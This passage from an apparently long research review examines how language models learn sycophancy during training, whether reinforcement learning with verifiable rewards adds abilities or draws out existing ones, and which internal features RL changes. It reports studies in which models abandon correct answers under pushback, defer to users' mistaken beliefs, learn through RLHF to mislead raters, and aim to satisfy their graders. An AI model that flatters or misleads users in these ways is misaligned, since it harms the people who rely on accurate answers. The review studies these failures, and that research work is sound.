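- They backed down when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They moved towards a wrong answer that the user had tentatively suggested, which cut accuracy by up to 27%, in Llama 2.
- They analysed famous poems under the wrong poet's name when the user had misattributed them, although they could name the right poet when asked.

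Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the ratings. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's comparison data on 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model used these labels to predict which answer people had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

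The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer usually scored below a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model. The 95% therefore shows how far the scores can go wrong when answers are selected this way, and ordinary sycophantic answers would probably outscore corrections less often. Crowd-workers who judged similar pairs without internet access also became less reliable on harder misconceptions.

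During RL training, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when Sharma and colleagues instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured fell. Sycophancy was also present before RL began, so they suspected that pretraining and training on example answers had contributed.

Shapira and colleagues later explained how both outcomes could occur. They wrote prompts containing a user's mistaken belief, had a model produce 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others.

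People can also reward errors they did not already believe. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares how accurately people judged a model's work before and after RLHF. The results indicate that ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive, can make a model better at convincing people that wrong answers are right.

### Which stage of training teaches it

Many researchers thought the ratings were the main source of sycophancy. Two studies from late 2026 measured sycophancy at each stage of training in models whose developers had published the intermediate versions, and both found that ratings contributed less than this.

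Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on three model families of 3 to 8 billion parameters. After training on example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after training on preferences. The preference stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 points at the preference stage and by 11.7 points in the final stage, which used RL with checkable answers and no raters.

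Human approval could still have influenced training earlier, because frontier models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizeable portion of the example answers. The study's preference stage also used methods that learn directly from the compared pairs, without a separate reward model, so the result may not fully apply to RLHF.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. They gave 13 versions of five model families multiple-choice questions, some with a claim in the prompt such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model shifted towards the claimed answer, and a professor's claim moved it further than an unreliable stranger's. Across ten such comparisons, the direction of the difference was the same in base models and their finished versions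 in 196 of 200 cases. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore comes from pretraining.

The tendency to back down in conversation appeared later, after the models had trained on example answers. When a user objected without giving a reason or another answer, the base models mostly kept their correct answers and almost never gave up the ones they held most firmly. The finished models dropped more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of the most firmly held ones. Preference training then weakened this tendency in the Tülu 3 family and strengthened it in OLMo 2.

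The two studies disagree about base models. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, base models gave up correct answers 59 to 78% of the time, more often than the models trained from them. That test used a series of escalating rebuttals, some with citations, and another model graded the free-form answers, whereas Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and scored a single-letter answer. Base models may give in to something that looks like evidence but not to a bare objection.

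### A familiar wrong goal

Sycophantic behaviour doesn't prove that a model's learned objective is approval. A model that backs down when challenged may only have learned a habit from examples in which the assistant apologises, or it may treat the objection as evidence. In 2025 and 2026, researchers directly studied whether models go further and aim to satisfy whatever grades them.

If a model did learn to seek approval, it would be using a concept that people already have. Human writing is full of flatterers, courtiers and salespeople, so a base model's training data describes approval-seeking at least as often as goodness. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each of their models that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. Another model rated the answers' sycophancy out of 100, and adding the direction raised the rating from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu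 3, but barely changed it for OLMo 3.

This failure can therefore happen without any alien feature. A researcher who identified the concepts of both goodness and approval inside a model would still have to find out which one controls its answers when a rater would be fooled, which is when human labels are wrong.

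## 2025 to 2026: whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the pretrained model lacked

In mathematics and programming, a program can grade a model's work more strictly than human raters, who can be fooled. It compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). OpenAI's o1 model was an early large-scale example. DeepSeek then applied RLVR directly to a base model, with no training on example answers in between, and the model's solutions became longer and began to include checks of its own work. Many people saw this as the language-model counterpart of AlphaGo Zero.

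If RLVR only makes a model use its inherited abilities more often, RL has had little opportunity to build alien features, and any goals it produces probably consist of inherited parts. If RLVR creates abilities, it must have built something new in the network, which might be alien. But a new ability is only weak evidence of alien features, because it can also be a new combination of familiar parts.

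### Counting attempts

The usual test gives the base model many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 2%, that chance is 2% for one attempt, 48% for 32 and 99.4% for 256.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RL raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful, even though it can now solve only one of the two problems.

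Something like this happened when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, and did the same for models that start from further training on code and pictures. The trained models won at small *k*. Somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then passed them. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

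| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Nearly all the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps. After that, the model kept improving on its training problems but gained only about three points on new ones.

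On the 2024 AIME, an American high school math competition with 30 questions, a Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 questions at least once. A publicly released RL version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Training can also raise pass@k, the share of questions a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every *k*, so the measure isn't inherently biased against trained models.

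Du and colleagues found a similar result on a smaller scale. They collected 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL, when it gave its most probable answer, and got right after RL. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR, as currently practised, doesn't produce new reasoning. They contrast it with Go programs, which start from nothing and keep improving. A language model has a vastly larger set of possible outputs, so it can't find any reward without relying on its pretraining, which then keeps it close to what it already does.

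Yue and colleagues' own run, though, made only about 460,000 attempts over 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each. That is about 230 attempts per training problem, fewer than the 256 they used to measure coverage. On any one problem, training would rarely have found a solution that the base model missed in testing. Lessons can carry over from one problem to another, but this run had little chance to reinforce anything rare. They also tried 32 attempts per problem at each step, which helped slightly, and left open whether the trained model would overtake the base model with much more training.

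### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with useless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, where it started at 49.4%.

| What the grader rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
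| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

A random reward can't teach mathematics, so the 21-point gain must come from something the model already had. One candidate is its habit of writing solutions as Python code, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, about 65% of its answers used code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training, over 90% of its answers used code.

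In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can favour a useful habit because of *clipping*. The training algorithm reuses each batch of attempts for several small updates and stops pushing on a token once its probability has moved too far, say by 20% of its starting value. A token that starts at 30% can rise to 36% or fall to 24% before the pushing stops. For a token that starts at 90%, the downward pushes stop at 72%, but the upward ones never stop because the limit would be 108%. Random rewards therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do, which happened to help in Qwen's case.

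The effect depended on the model, and Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from these rewards or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy graders, lists two rival explanations and calls the question open. One is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. The other is that the clipping effect is too small to matter and strong models gain from almost any training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of training with random rewards and clipping mainly to changes in how varied the model's answers are.

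Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baseline scores in several RL papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official releases and standardised evaluations. They argue that some baselines were too low, so part of the gain would only make up for an awkward prompt. Shao and colleagues do report that the model's initial accuracy is very sensitive to the prompt. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the model's training data, rewards other than those for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers did clearly better.

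A later experiment suggests that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts that asked for a mathematics solution but had random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best runs. Choosing the best of 32 runs for each type of prompt by accuracy puts back some of the information that the rewards left out, but none of the runs trained on actual problems.

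*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) finds that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer can elicit reasoning close to that of its RL-trained counterpart. "Alright" works as a cue for Qwen3. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests that explanation on harder competition problems, and its subtitle describes RL's contribution as a few decisions the base model would not make.

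### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A base model guesses better than chance, so its pass@1024 could be high even with very little reasoning.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and had an 8-billion-parameter model check each solution several times. When pass@k counted only answers, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every *k* up to 1,024.

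One explanation of why rewarding correct answers improves reasoning is that a sound argument reaches the right answer with probability α, and a flawed one with a lower probability β. If a share *p* of attempts are sound, a sound attempt earns on average (1 − *p*)(α − β) more than the mean reward. With α = 0.9, β = 0.05 and *p* = 0.1, that is 0.765, while a flawed attempt earns 0.085 less than the mean. The updates therefore favour sound arguments even though the grader checks only the answers. If the model can easily guess or remember the answers, β rises and the advantage shrinks.

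This argument needs *p* to be above zero, so it explains how RL makes sound reasoning common but not how RL could produce reasoning that the model never attempts. The timing also looks like elicitation, because when Wen and colleagues repeated the training, sound solutions to the 2024 AIME became clearly more frequent within 20 steps.

The evidence about guessing is mixed. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that their base model solved and found a correct argument for 24 of 25. On the hardest AIME questions, they found one for five of six. Wen and colleagues assessed far more solutions but relied mainly on an automatic judge, which had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and might be biased toward solutions in that style. They checked some of its verdicts by hand. RL's advantage was also much less visible on easier tests, and RL brought no improvement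 on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

### Longer training and new procedures

The main early claim that RL can add abilities came from Mingjie Liu and colleagues' 2025 work on prolonged RL (ProRL). In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) describe Liu's group as arguing that longer training can let a model solve some problems that its base model failed even with extensive sampling. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's group saw new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged a drop in pass@k. Liu's group suspected that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and covered only one subject.

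With an ordinary language model, it is hard to tell whether a behaviour was absent before RL or only rare. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language. Each of the language's 20 letters can expand into one or more strings, and each of those strings contracts back into only one letter. The training data consisted of chains in which each step was a single expansion or contraction. They then used RL to reward the model for getting from a long string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the step-by-step route was too long to fit within that limit.

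Before RL, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts by merging steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" can go straight to "a". No such shortcut appeared in pretraining. These shortcuts began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts the model used were ones it had found earlier.

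Training the model only to copy successful attempts brought faster gains at first but then stalled. A successful attempt may contain an invalid step that did no harm, and copying the attempt reinforces that step too. RL also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so steps common in failures become rarer.

The result depended on the pretraining data. Models that had seen few contractions in a row never reliably developed shortcuts, and neither did a control model that saw as many contractions but not in a row.

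Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same thing in a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B. They taught it by example to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, using made-up symbols so that it couldn't rely on what it already knew. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts per circuit, and every success used at least one merged step. The model also learned to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with "X", which training had never required, and applied this correctly in seven of nine circuits.

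This is the clearest evidence that RL can add something, but the problems were hard because of the length limit. The model could already do the single steps, and with more room it might have solved many of these circuits one step at a time. It gained reusable shortcuts, much as a chess player learns to see a fork as one thing. Anyone who knows the rules can check each shortcut, so the procedures themselves are not alien, though the features inside the network could still be.

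Other work shows ways to reach abilities that ordinary RL misses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a new ability would show on exactly the problems where no attempt succeeds. The experiments in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) mixed easier search tasks with harder ones the base model couldn't solve. On the easier tasks, the model learned skills such as backtracking from a dead end, and training reward on the whole mixture eventually reached its maximum. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes sudden success late in training on families of coding problems that would have counted as failures in a shorter run. In a more modest case, Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have levelled off, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

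The shrinking coverage that Yue and colleagues found can also be avoided. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) added a reward bonus for answers that produced different internal activity in the model from other answers to the same prompt. With many attempts per problem, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct did worse after ordinary RL than before it, but not after RL with the bonus. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained with the bonus did as well in 80 attempts as the ordinary RL model did in 256. The bonus measures novelty using the model's pretrained representations, so even this exploration starts from inherited features.

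### Eliciting and teaching

One way to tell whether training added an ability or brought out one the model already had is to measure how much the model had to learn from the training data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures this in bits. It adds up the bits needed to encode each training label with the model as it is at that point in training, then subtracts the bits needed to encode the same labels with the final model.

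Suppose a finished model needs 0.1 bits for each of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, or 100 bits in total. A model that guesses on the first five labels, at 1 bit each, and then matches the finished model needs 104.5 bits. This pattern, with an excess of only 4.5 bits, looks like elicitation. If the bits needed per label instead fall steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first 500 labels, the total is 325, an excess of 225, which looks more like teaching.

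*Bits That Count* applies the measure to arithmetic, reading, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to the same standard, and sometimes takes just one example. An earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, counted parameters instead. It found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

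A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, so the graders in Yue and colleagues' 450-step run supplied at most 58 kilobytes of feedback. That is plenty for eliciting abilities the model already has, but little for teaching it a new subject. This limit doesn't rule out new abilities, since AlphaZero's only outside feedback was the result of each game. But AlphaZero also learned from its own search, which most RL on language models doesn't include.

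Skills that pretraining barely covered seem slow to learn. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to reason in each of 28 ciphers. Accuracy on mathematics problems was higher for ciphers that were more common in pretraining data, and it improved only slowly with more fine-tuning data. Models could often translate a cipher into English but not reason in it. The study didn't use RL, so it bears on the question only indirectly.

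In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned from written explanations that combined a language model's prose with specialist chess knowledge, then underwent reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The RL stage improved its performance on beginner and intermediate puzzles, but on expert puzzles it helped little or made performance worse. The paper's explanation is that the model's reasoning on complex puzzles was too unreliable for RL to build on.

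### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard up to about 1,000 attempts as realistic. But RL training may involve far more. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of being missed in a test of 1,024, but would turn up about 100 times in a million training attempts. Researchers could therefore call the ability new because the test missed it, or elicited because it must have appeared during training.

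Results also depend on how much RL can gain by making existing solutions more frequent. Qwen2.5-7B solved 10% of its training problems on the first attempt and 67% within 256, so it had a lot to gain this way. In the artificial language, the model had no solutions to reinforce at the hardest levels, and the length limit blocked the familiar method. Shortcuts there also took thousands of iterations to spread, while Yue and colleagues and Shao and colleagues trained for a few hundred steps, though step counts aren't directly comparable between models of such different sizes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also concludes that conflicting findings often reflect how well the base model already suits the task.

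The experiments suggest that short RL runs on familiar mathematics and code are better explained as drawing out abilities the pretrained model already had than as adding new ones. Longer runs on unfamiliar tasks can produce new procedures, but the ones researchers could inspect were built from components already in the pretrained model.

How far this applies to frontier models is unknown. Most of the published experiments use models of at most 32 billion parameters, because RL is expensive. Developers of the strongest models generally don't release the base model, the RL problems or the number of training steps, and without the base model outsiders can't run the pass@k comparison. Those models may have had far more RL on far more varied tasks, which are the conditions under which new procedures appeared in smaller models. Even a proof that no mathematician had found wouldn't show that RL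 added the ability unless someone could check how often the base model would have found it.

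## 2025 to 2026: which internal features reinforcement learning changes

Sampling a base model many times shows which problems it could already solve, but not what RL changed inside it. Since late 2025, several groups have used shared autoencoders and crosscoders to compare models' features before and after post-training. If RL builds skills or goals out of alien features, those features should appear in these comparisons. The models have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the training was on mathematics.

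### What short training strengthens

Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct 600 steps of RL on mathematics and kept 13 copies from along the way, including the starting model. The single autoencoder that they fitted to all the copies, at layer 27 of 28, has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active at a time. The *drift* of feature *i* is the change in its average strength:

Δᵢ = āᵢ(*T*) − āᵢ(0), where āᵢ(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σₙ *z*ₙᵢ(*t*)

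Here *z*ₙᵢ(*t*) is the strength of feature *i* on prompt *n* after *t* training steps, *N* is the number of prompts, and *T* is the last step. A feature that averages 0.20 at the start and 0.26 at the end has a drift of +0.06.

About ten features drifted substantially. The largest drift grew with depth, from 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 to 0.060 at layer 27. The features that RL strengthened respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step, and the symbols that open and close a formula. The features it weakened respond to connecting text and to the people, objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

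Layout mattered because the grader gave a reward only when the right number appeared in a box or between answer tags. Du and colleagues therefore scored each answer twice, once by the grader's rule and once accepting the right number in any form. They also steered the starting model by adding the directions of the strengthened features, without any training.

| Model | Right, in the required wrapper | Right, in any form | Used the wrapper |
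|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, steered at dose 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Before RL, steered at dose 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain from RL, but in these results it recovers slightly more than all of it. Steering with random directions produced no such peak. Most of the gain was in how the model presented its answers. On one school-level problem, the model reached the correct answer, 7, before RL but lost the point for not marking it. After RL it did essentially the same arithmetic and added the marker. The margins of error imply a test of only about 120 problems, so the small differences in the third column mean little.

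The separate test used 29 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after RL. Even before RL, the model solved them 23.5% of the time on a single sampled attempt, 78% within eight and all of them within 64.

Longer training improved the model's mathematical ability itself. Removing the small set of arithmetic features that the trained model depended on cut its accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on school problems and from 20.8% to 11.7% on the harder MATH-500 set. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. Steering the model before RL, by holding the arithmetic features at a fixed strength, raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL.

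The two models seem to differ in how long these features stay active. In the RL-trained model they stayed active throughout a solution, while in the model without RL they faded as the solution went on. RL apparently taught the model to sustain a computation it could already start. Comparing lists of the two models' features would miss this change, because the same features appear in both.

A comparison with prompting also suggests that RL did more on harder problems. Showing a model without RL training a few worked examples raised its score on school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% with RL. On MATH-500, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%.

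The main experiment has several weaknesses. Alibaba had already post-trained the starting model, so the drift shows the effect of further RL on an assistant, not of RL on a base model. The researchers measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model began writing its solution. Averaging can also hide a feature that gets stronger on some prompts and weaker on others. In 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, the most strengthened features were again about formatting, but tests of whether they had any causal effect were inconclusive.

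### Reward compared with copying

Unlike the study by Du and colleagues, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* compares RL with another kind of training. Its researchers trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One version learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, which here meant copying full solutions written by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. The other learned by RL, with a reward for the correct final answer.

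For the two Qwen models, they then fitted one crosscoder to the original model and both trained versions. The length of a feature's direction in each model shows how much that model uses it, so the share that belongs to the RL version is

*S*(RL) = ‖*d*(RL)‖ / (‖*d*(original)‖ + ‖*d*(copying)‖ + ‖*d*(RL)‖)

where ‖*d*‖ is the length of the feature's direction in that model. A feature that all three use equally scores 1/3, and one that exists only in the RL version scores 1. Copying produced many features that belonged almost entirely to the copying version. RL produced far fewer of its own and mostly changed the strength of features that the models shared.

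Copying and RL both improved Qwen3-4B's mathematics a lot, but they had opposite effects on its score on a set of school science questions. It scored 78.5% before training, 51.8% after copying and 89.5% after RL.

The contrast between the methods may come partly from the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and was 50 times higher for copying than for RL. Copying also trained the model to imitate another model's way of writing, which would change features even if the model learned no mathematics. The crosscoder covered only the middle layer, and Du and colleagues found that RL changed the middle layers much less than the late ones.

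The researchers also claim that RL builds its own features slowly and keeps reshuffling them, whereas copying settles on a set of features early. This claim is weaker because they fitted a separate crosscoder to each stage of training, so the same feature number may refer to different features at different stages. If few features are strongly specific to the RL version, a ranking of the top 50 could also change from stage to stage mostly by chance.

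They then looked for the features behind RL's gains outside mathematics. They took questions that the original model got wrong and the RL version got right, and kept the features that were more active in the RL version on all five question sets. This left 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the RL versions miss 14% to 46% of the questions. Setting them to a high value in the original models made those models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly.

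These gains are less impressive than they look, because the original model got every one of these questions wrong. On a question with four options, switching to a different option at random would give the right answer a third of the time, and Qwen3-4B gained 36% on a four-option set. Some of the other gains are too large to explain this way, but the paper describes no test with randomly chosen features, which would have shown whether the choice of features mattered.

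An earlier crosscoder study also found that training a model to imitate another adds features. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama model with a version trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The study looked for features that raise or lower the chance of the word "wait", which such models often write before they reconsider. Many of these features were shared, but some belonged only to the imitating version, especially among those that made "wait" less likely. Troitskii and colleagues warn, however, that crosscoders sort features into shared and model-specific ones imperfectly. Steering with individual features produced familiar habits, such as starting the problem again, expressing uncertainty or wrapping up.

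### Features that look new

Two studies from 2026 report features that RL seems to have created. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through 58 steps of RL, using an autoencoder with 24,576 features at layer 16. Its researchers gave each feature a score for how closely it goes with reasoning:

score = *R* · *H*^α − *O*

*R* is the feature's share of all feature activity on reasoning words, and *O* is its share on other words. *H* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the feature responds across different groups of reasoning words. α sets how much *H* counts.

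Thirteen features scored about zero early in training and clearly above zero at the end. The researchers describe four of them. One responds to the phrase that introduces a final answer, one to the opening words of a step such as "Identify the condition", one to "we can write", and one to verbs such as "test" and "start". The researchers conclude that RL built these behaviours from scratch.

The evidence doesn't show that the 13 features emerged during RL. The tracking starts at step 2, so it doesn't cover the base model, and a score of zero doesn't mean that a feature is inactive. For example, when *H* is 1, a feature that accounts for 0.20% of the activity on reasoning words and 0.20% on other words scores zero. If RL raises the first share to 0.25%, the feature seems to emerge even though it was already active. The researchers also fitted the autoencoder only to the fully trained model,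 and they didn't steer or remove any of the 13 features to see what they do.

The same paper compared training on problems of different difficulty, sorted by how many of eight attempts the model got right. Training on problems it always solved strengthened 5 features that no other set strengthened. The count was 4 for problems it sometimes solved and 35 for problems it failed all eight times. Yet the hardest problems helped least, raising the average over five mathematics tests from 30.9% to 31.9%, compared with 38.1% after training on the middle group. The number of new-looking features was therefore a poor guide to how much the model had learned.

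The second study has a better candidate for a new feature. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that RL had taught to call outside tools, such as a function that splits a list. To call a tool, the model must write the tool's name and inputs in a fixed template. Most of the 48 crosscoders they trained reserve some features for each model, typically 3% to 10% of the total, and the two models share the rest.

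Shportko and colleagues took one feature reserved for the RL version and multiplied its strength by 32 in that version. On 40 prompts, the share of answers that named a valid tool rose by 65 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points. One feature was enough at seven of the nine layers they tried. With a crosscoder that had no reserved features, they needed 33 features to gain 70 points.

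The feature responds to the template itself. In the paper's example, the prompt lists several tools, and the unsteered model replies with a request for more details. After steering, it makes up a user request to split a list into pairs, then writes a well-formed call to the right function. This counts as a success because the score only checks that the name in the call matches some tool in the prompt. The feature seems to control whether the model makes a call, which is much narrower than recognizing when a tool would help.

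The exclusivity also comes partly from the crosscoder's design. Features reserved for the RL version will learn something regardless, so a reserved feature doesn't prove that the base model lacks it. Shared features had nearly as much effect, adding 62.5 points when the researchers steered 38 of them together. Shportko and colleagues don't claim that RL gave the model an ability it wholly lacked, and they didn't look for the prompt that would get the most out of the base model. When they replaced the base model's activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the model named a valid tool in 6.8% of cases on average, up from zero, but never produced the template.

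### How well things are going

Paragraph breaks and tool templates are parts of a skill, but two other studies are relevant to goals because they examine how a model represents success.

In *How's it going?* (2026), Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained language models by RL to walk through a maze of emoji. Moving onto a triangular ruler earned a reward, moving onto a card index earned a punishment, and receipts were neutral. They chose these emoji because none has a strong emotional association, so anything the model linked to them would come from the reward. In a control, they swapped the rewarded and punished emoji and got the same effects.

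The researchers extracted two directions from the trained models. The reward direction is the average activity on moves that led to the ruler, minus the average on all other moves. The punishment direction is the same difference for moves that led to the card index. They then tested these directions on tasks unrelated to mazes. Steering with the punishment direction made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more often, express more uncertainty and keep backtracking in their reasoning. The punishment direction also raised the probability of words about failure and impossibility, and aligned with negative emotions. The reward direction did the opposite. On mathematics and general knowledge questions, the reward direction was more active when the model's answer was right, even among answers given with equal confidence.

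Han and colleagues call this a *functional welfare* axis. Welfare here means how well things are going for a system relative to its goals. They use "functional" to limit the claim to behaviour, and they don't claim that the models feel anything.

The directions for rewarded and punished moves are almost exactly opposite. Some opposition is expected, because each direction subtracts an average that includes the other group. If rewarded, punished and neutral moves produced activity at three equally distant points, the cosine between the two directions would be −0.5, where −1 means exactly opposite. In reply to a reader who raised this, Han said that the result also held when they subtracted only the neutral moves. Three equally distant points would then give +0.5, so the subtraction does not explain the opposition.

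Most important for this report, the axis existed before the maze training. The researchers added directions from a trained model to a model that had not been trained on the maze, and the directions had the same effects on mood, confidence, backtracking and refusal. This worked even in models with no post-training, although in those models the axis didn't respond to the maze's rewards. The maze training had apparently connected two arbitrary emoji to a representation of good and bad that pretraining had already built.

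The conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, reports that the effects largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced RL, so reward itself may not be essential. Any training that teaches a model to favour some outcomes over others may therefore use this axis. Han also acknowledges that reward could act on other directions that nobody can interpret, which would make the welfare axis only one part of the change. The method could easily miss such directions because it computes a single average difference and then interprets it.

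Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) provide independent support in *The Value Axis*, having found a similar direction in Qwen3-8B by a different method. They wrote 300 conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule for editing paragraphs and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. They took the model's activity just after the assistant first applied the rule correctly right away, and subtracted the activity just before that point in the same paragraph. The resulting direction generalized to new rules. Activity along it was also higher for correct code than for code with errors, and dropped when the model backtracked in a mathematics problem. Steering the model along the direction suppressed backtracking, and steering it the opposite way induced backtracking.

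The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", over others. They used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The preferred word had the highest value among the options in 21% of tests before training, roughly the rate expected by chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The trained models also wrote code with fewer comments when they had to use the preferred word in variable names, as if the word had made them more confident in the program. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote more comments when they had to use it.

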